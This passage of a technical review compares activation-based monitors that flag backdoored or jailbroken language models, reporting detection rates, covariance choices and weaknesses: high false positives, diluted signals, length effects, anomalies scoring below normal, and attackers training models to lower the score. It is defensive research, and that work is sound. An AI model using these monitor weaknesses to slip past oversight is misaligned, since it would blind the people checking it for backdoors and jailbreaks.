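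Greenewald and Hero's sensor network is still the closest precedent for a joint monitor. Existing language-model monitors use parts of the full covariance, and their results give some idea of which parts matter.

### A separate covariance for each layer

Johnston and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned a character from one group, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it mentioned a character from another group, such as Bob. The tasks included arithmetic, comparing city populations and judging sentiment.

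The researchers fitted their detectors only to easy questions with Alice-like names, then measured how well the detectors picked out the Bob-like cases among hard questions with new names. The names matter because every normal prompt in an earlier version of the test contained "Alice", so a detector could succeed by reacting to the absence of that name. With 16 names in each group, detection using the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations improved on only one task, modular addition, and got much worse on many others.

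The table gives the average AUROC over tasks. The local outlier factor scores a point by comparing how isolated it is with how isolated its nearest neighbours are.

| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Mahalanobis distance after a normalising flow | – | 0.737 |
| Diagonal Mahalanobis distance on sparse autoencoder features | – | 0.729 |
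| Number of sparse autoencoder features never active in calibration | – | 0.737 |
| Quantum entropy | 0.936 | 0.791 |

Quantum entropy did best, but it had more information than the other monitors because it uses a batch of unlabelled test texts. It whitens the batch's activations with the covariance of normal activations, then gives extra weight to the direction in which the whitened batch varies most. This works well when the batch contains many anomalies of one kind, as it did here, but a monitor that has to catch the first anomaly can't use it.

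Scores vary much less among the other detectors than across tasks. On Llama, the average over detectors was 0.89 to 0.97 for the five arithmetic tasks and 0.42 to 0.53 for the other five. Some of those five results are uninformative because Llama had failed to learn the faulty rule. But Llama did learn the rule for city populations and sentiment, and the averages there were only 0.49 and 0.53.

Johnston and colleagues explained most of this variation with a simple ratio, the squared distance between the two groups' mean activations divided by the total variance. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Total variance comes mostly from the high-variance directions, so a shift along a low-variance direction would barely change the ratio. The Mahalanobis distance's performance still rose and fell with the ratio, so either the anomalies didn't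 lie mainly in low-variance directions or the detectors estimated those directions too poorly to benefit.

The flow and the sparse autoencoder came from the original Llama model, before fine-tuning. The research group EleutherAI reports in an update on this work that the Mahalanobis distance performed nearly the same after the flow as on raw activations, on each task. The flow's probability density did much worse, with an average AUROC of 0.581. The group concluded that a model could develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods would miss, and gave the work lower priority.

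#### Combining the layers

Adding up separate layer scores can help a great deal. In an earlier update, EleutherAI gives results for the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations, with a separate covariance for each layer:

| Task | Average AUROC of single layers | AUROC of all layers combined |
|---|---|---|
| City populations | 0.635 | 1.000 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.821 | 0.988 |
| Modular addition | 0.885 | 1.000 |
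| Natural language inference | 0.546 | 0.568 |

The combined score ignores correlations between layers, so none of this improvement comes from them. A joint monitor that outperforms a single-layer monitor may therefore do so only because it uses more layers.

EleutherAI also ran the closest thing to a direct test of a joint covariance, although not on activations. The group estimated how much the model's answer would change if each attention head's output were replaced by its average. With 32 heads in each of Mistral's 32 layers, this gives 1,024 numbers per prompt. A second set of features, called probe shift, compares each effect on the answer with the effect on a linear predictor of that answer at an intermediate layer. The group scored both sets in two ways:

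| Features and task | Separate covariance for each layer | One covariance for all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Head effects, average over tasks | 0.805 | 0.755 |
| Head effects, hemispheres | 0.666 | 0.850 |
| Head effects, modular addition | 0.815 | 0.483 |
| Probe shift, average over tasks | 0.848 | 0.837 |
| Probe shift, multiplication | 0.877 | 0.959 |
| Probe shift, modular addition | 0.960 | 0.779 |

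The joint covariance did worse on average but much better on some tasks. For the head effects, it has about 525,000 distinct entries, compared with 17,000 for the 32 separate matrices, so estimation error could plausibly explain the tasks where it did worse. A Kronecker product of a layer factor and a head factor would have only 1,056 entries, but there is little reason to expect it to fit, because head 5 in one layer has no particular relation to head 5 in the next.

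### A covariance across layers

The monitor by Min and colleagues, Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting, does model correlations between layers. It works at the last prompt token, before the model has generated anything:

1. Subtract each layer's activations from the next layer's to get the changes δ_l.
2. Standardise every coordinate of each change with its mean and standard deviation over 200 harmless examples, then take the length of the resulting vector: s_l = ‖(δ_l − μ_l) / σ_l‖.
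3. Standardise each layer's score s_l in the same way to get z_l.
4. Estimate the covariance of the L layer scores with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage and invert it to get P.
5. Compute D = √((z − z̄)ᵀ P (z − z̄)), where z̄ is the average of z over the harmless examples, and block the prompt if D is above the threshold.

The monitor slows the model by less than 0.1%, but it ignores all correlations between hidden coordinates. Step 2 also discards the direction of each deviation, so the covariance in step 4 describes only how the sizes of deviations vary together across layers.

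#### Detection rates

Min and colleagues tested four chat models. For the backdoor tests, they fine-tuned each model to insult the user or refuse to answer whenever a hidden trigger appeared. Seven kinds of trigger and two behaviours gave 14 tests per model. The jailbreak tests used the original models and three types of attack: DAN prompts (which tell the model to play an AI without rules), softer role-play, and GCG (which appends an automatically optimised string of gibberish).

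| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor attacks that still succeeded | 9.4% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| False positives in backdoor tests | 12.4% | 15.2% | 14.8% | 15.6% |
| DAN prompts detected | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Softer role-play detected | 62% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| GCG prompts detected | 65.5% | 84.5% | 99% | 99% |
| Harmful requests without a jailbreak detected | 27% | 65% | 61% | 92% |
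| False positives in jailbreak tests | 13.0% | 16.5% | 17.0% | 22.0% |

The backdoor averages for Llama and the larger Qwen model each include one test that Min and colleagues exclude from their main figures because the fine-tuned model misbehaved even without the trigger. Excluding those tests lowers the averages to 4.2% and 1.3%.

These detection rates are impressive for a method that needs no examples of attacks, but the false positive rates are too high for most uses. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, a monitor with a 15% false positive rate raises about 150 false alarms for every attack it catches.

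The threshold was meant to give a 10% false positive rate, but the rate exceeded 10% in 53 of the 56 backdoor tests. Min and colleagues attribute this to random error from using only 200 calibration examples. Random error should lower the rate about as often as it raises it, unless the tests have the same error because they share calibration texts. Their leave-one-out procedure may also raise the rate, because it refits the layer covariance without the omitted example but still includes that example in the means and standard deviations from step 2. This makes the calibration scores too low, by about 1% per layer for Gaussian data.

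Attackers who can train the model can also train it to lower a score of this kind.

#### Different layers for different attacks

GCG and DAN attack prompts produced their largest deviations in the first six layers, while backdoors were usually easiest to detect in the middle or late layers. Min and colleagues place prompt injections in the middle layers, but in three of the four models, the strongest signal from text injected into coding questions was in the late layers.

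A monitor with no labelled attacks can't know in advance which layer to read. For comparison, Min and colleagues tested the same method with only the third-from-last layer:

| Backdoor tests | Attacks that succeeded, one layer | Attacks that succeeded, all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, average | 9.7% | 9.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, average | 14.2% | 0.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B, average | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, average | 8.2% | 6.8% |
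| Llama, refusal after a date prefix | 41.5% | 5.5% |
| Llama, refusal after several combined triggers | 0.5% | 30.0% |

Using all layers avoids the worst failures of a badly chosen layer, but it can dilute a strong signal, as the last row shows. Suppose the 32 layer scores were independent and Gaussian, and an attack raised only one of them. With 10% false positives, a check on that layer alone would catch half of the attacks if they raised its score by 1.3 standard deviations, while the joint score would catch half only if the rise were 3.4 standard deviations. Correlation between the layers would narrow this gap, because an isolated rise would then break the usual pattern.

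The comparison doesn't show what the covariance contributes, because it also changes the number of layers. It has no control that simply sums the same layer scores, so the improvement on Qwen2.5 7B could have the same cause as EleutherAI's improvement on city populations.

#### Calibration in a new setting

Min and colleagues tested their monitor for prompt injections on emails and coding questions with hidden instructions. Calibration on general instructions didn't transfer to either setting, so they calibrated on harmless examples from each setting. The monitor then caught every injection written as ordinary text, with a false positive rate of 13% to 19%. It also caught all the malicious code hidden in emails. In coding questions, where code is normal, it caught from 43% of malicious code on Llama to 100% on the larger Qwen model.

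The monitor failed to predict wrong answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Its AUROC was between 0.475 and 0.580. It used only the question, whereas LOTUS also uses the activations from the model's answer.

### Following the score while the model writes

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, monitor the answer as it appears. They first select the eight layers where jailbreaks stand out most. At each of these layers, they fit one Gaussian to activations from 8,000 harmless instructions and another to activations from 10,000 malicious ones. The score for layer l at token t is the difference between the two Mahalanobis distances:

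r[l, t] = d²_harmless − d²_malicious

TrajGuard smooths this score over a window of eight tokens, averages it over the eight layers and then applies a running average. If the result stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, a language model reads the text so far and decides whether to stop the answer.

Across twelve types of attack, the full system, which includes a language model that acts as judge, reduced the average success rate from between 52% and 75%, depending on the model, to between 2% and 10%. Without the judge, false positives on harmless prompts rose from 1.0% to 18.4%, about as high as in Min and colleagues' tests.

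TrajGuard uses a separate covariance for each layer but none across layers or tokens. It treats a steady deviation across tokens as the strongest evidence of an attack, whereas a joint covariance would give that deviation less weight if neighbouring tokens are normally correlated. TrajGuard's approach is reasonable when the designer already knows which direction is dangerous, and its 10,000 malicious examples provide that direction. But a text equally far from the malicious and benign groups scores zero, however unusual it is, so TrajGuard is closer to a classifier than to an anomaly detector.

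Liu and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts often look harmless at the last prompt token and drift towards the malicious group only as the model generates its answer. Llama 2 took more than 37 tokens to cross the threshold, while Vicuna crossed it almost immediately. For most attacks, TrajGuard intervened after 18 to 33 tokens. A monitor that reads only the last prompt token, like Min and colleagues' method, would miss this drift.

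### Scores that rank anomalies backwards

A Mahalanobis distance can also give anomalies lower scores than normal texts. In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, Saghir (2026) summarised the activations of a small Qwen model with nine numbers. Some described how the activations change direction from layer to layer, and others described how their spread over tokens changes with depth. Saghir estimated the 9 × 9 covariance of these numbers from 200 to 250 normal texts. This covariance covers both layers and tokens, but only through the nine summary numbers.

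Saghir tested the distance on held-out texts, comparing normal and anomalous texts of similar length. The labelled classifier in the table is linear and uses the same nine numbers.

| Anomalies | AUROC of the distance | AUROC of the labelled classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.742 | – |
| Jailbreaks | 0.657 | – |
| Toxic chat messages | 0.457 | 0.656 |
| Hate speech | 0.444 | 0.644 |
| Ironic tweets | 0.435 | 0.614 |

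For the last three groups, the distance ranks anomalies slightly backwards, although the features clearly contain useful information. (The result for toxic messages is within the margin of error of chance.) The cause is a difference in spread. For any group of texts with mean ν and covariance C, the average squared distance is

(ν − μ)ᵀ P (ν − μ) + trace(PC)

where μ is the normal mean and P the inverse of the slightly regularised normal covariance. The first term measures how far the group's centre has moved, and the second how widely the group spreads around it. Suppose one feature has mean 0 and variance 1 in normal texts, but mean 0.5 and variance 0.25 in anomalous ones. The average squared distance is 1 for normal texts and 0.5 for anomalous texts, even though the anomalous group has moved away from the normal mean.

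In the hate speech data, the first term was 0.38 higher than for normal texts, but the second was 2.08 lower. When Saghir gave both groups the same spread, the AUROC rose from 0.444 to 0.545. The same change reduced the AUROC for spam from 0.742 to 0.636, because spam is more spread out than normal messages. It also uses the labels, so a monitor couldn't apply it.

A better covariance estimate wouldn't necessarily solve this, because a nearest-neighbour score also ranked the groups backwards on the ironic tweets, with an AUROC of 0.415. In ten further comparisons, however, five results were clearly above chance and none was clearly below it.

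The effect could be much stronger in a joint score with millions of variables, because small differences in spread add up. For 100-token texts in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the separable Gaussian model implies that anomalous texts with the normal mean but 1% less variance in every direction would score 26 standard deviations below normal texts on average. Real scores would vary more than the Gaussian model predicts, which would reduce the effect. A designer can guard against it by having the monitor also raise an alarm for unusually low scores.

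#### Text length

Saghir also shows how much differences in message length can inflate a detector's score. One of the other methods tested, which combines the spread of activations over tokens with their drift across layers, had an AUROC of 0.919 on spam, but only 0.530 when comparing messages of similar length. The Mahalanobis distance on the nine features still performed well on spam and jailbreaks under the same test.

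A joint score over tokens is especially sensitive to text length because every token adds to the total. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one extra token raises the expected score by 131,072, which is about 26 standard deviations for a 100-token text. The threshold therefore has to depend on length, and evaluations should compare normal and anomalous texts of similar length. Min and colleagues checked for this problem in their prompt injection tests. Longer injections tended to raise the score less, so added length can't explain those results.

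### Do relations between layers add anything?

The clearest evidence comes from image models. In *Representation Trajectories Matters*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to predict an image's activations at each layer from those at the previous layer, after subtracting the average for the image's class. Their anomaly score is the sum of the squared prediction errors, each divided by its variance on normal inputs. This method is a nonlinear version of the chain of layers described earlier, with a diagonal error covariance.

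Predictions from the same image's previous layer were better than predictions from another image's in all 16 tests, which is evidence that the relation between layers was real. The new score was then added to four existing detectors, and their FPR95, an error rate, was compared with and without it on 38 models and four benchmarks.

| Existing detector | Average reduction in FPR95 | Comparisons improved, out of 152 |
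|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, last layer | 8.75 points | 127 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, last layer | 8.67 points | 142 |
| Mahalanobis++, last layer | 4.33 points | 131 |
| X-Mahalanobis, several layers mixed | 2.69 points | 106 |

The improvement was smallest for X-Mahalanobis, which already mixes features from several layers. For anomalies that closely resembled the normal classes, its error fell by only 0.64 points on average, and 74 of the 152 comparisons improved. This suggests that part of the benefit for the other three detectors came from information at earlier layers and not from the way one layer follows another. X-Mahalanobis still improved somewhat overall, so the relations between layers probably help too. These models classify images into known classes, and subtracting a class average has no obvious equivalent for a general language model.

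### What labels add

Supervised probes are classifiers trained on labelled examples of normal and anomalous activations. Saghir's comparison isolates the effect of labels well because the classifier and the distance use the same nine numbers. For hate speech, using labels raised the AUROC from 0.444 to 0.644, which is more than most of the differences between unsupervised detectors.

Min and colleagues made a similar comparison on Llama with their layer scores. They trained a small neural network on labelled examples of some backdoor triggers and tested it on an unseen trigger. The attack success rate fell from 9.4% to 5.6%, although they don't report the network's false positive rate. Another classifier, based on decision trees, gave 58% of its weight to the third-from-last layer, so labels helped partly by showing which layer to read.

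They also compared their jailbreak results with LLMScan, a supervised detector that measures how the model's output changes when layers are skipped or tokens are replaced. LLMScan was trained on examples of each attack and had an AUROC of at least 0.98 in every test. On average, its AUROC was 0.16 higher than the unsupervised score's on Llama, but only 0.03 higher on the larger Qwen model. LLMScan also uses different features and needs 65 to 113 runs of the model for each prompt, so the labels may not be the only reason it did better.

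Labels are much less useful when they come from a different kind of anomaly than the one being detected. Johnston and colleagues trained a probe to separate common misconceptions from true statements, then used it to detect the faulty rules in their tests. The probe's average AUROC on Mistral was 0.642, compared with 0.816 for the Mahalanobis distance, which used no labelled anomalies.
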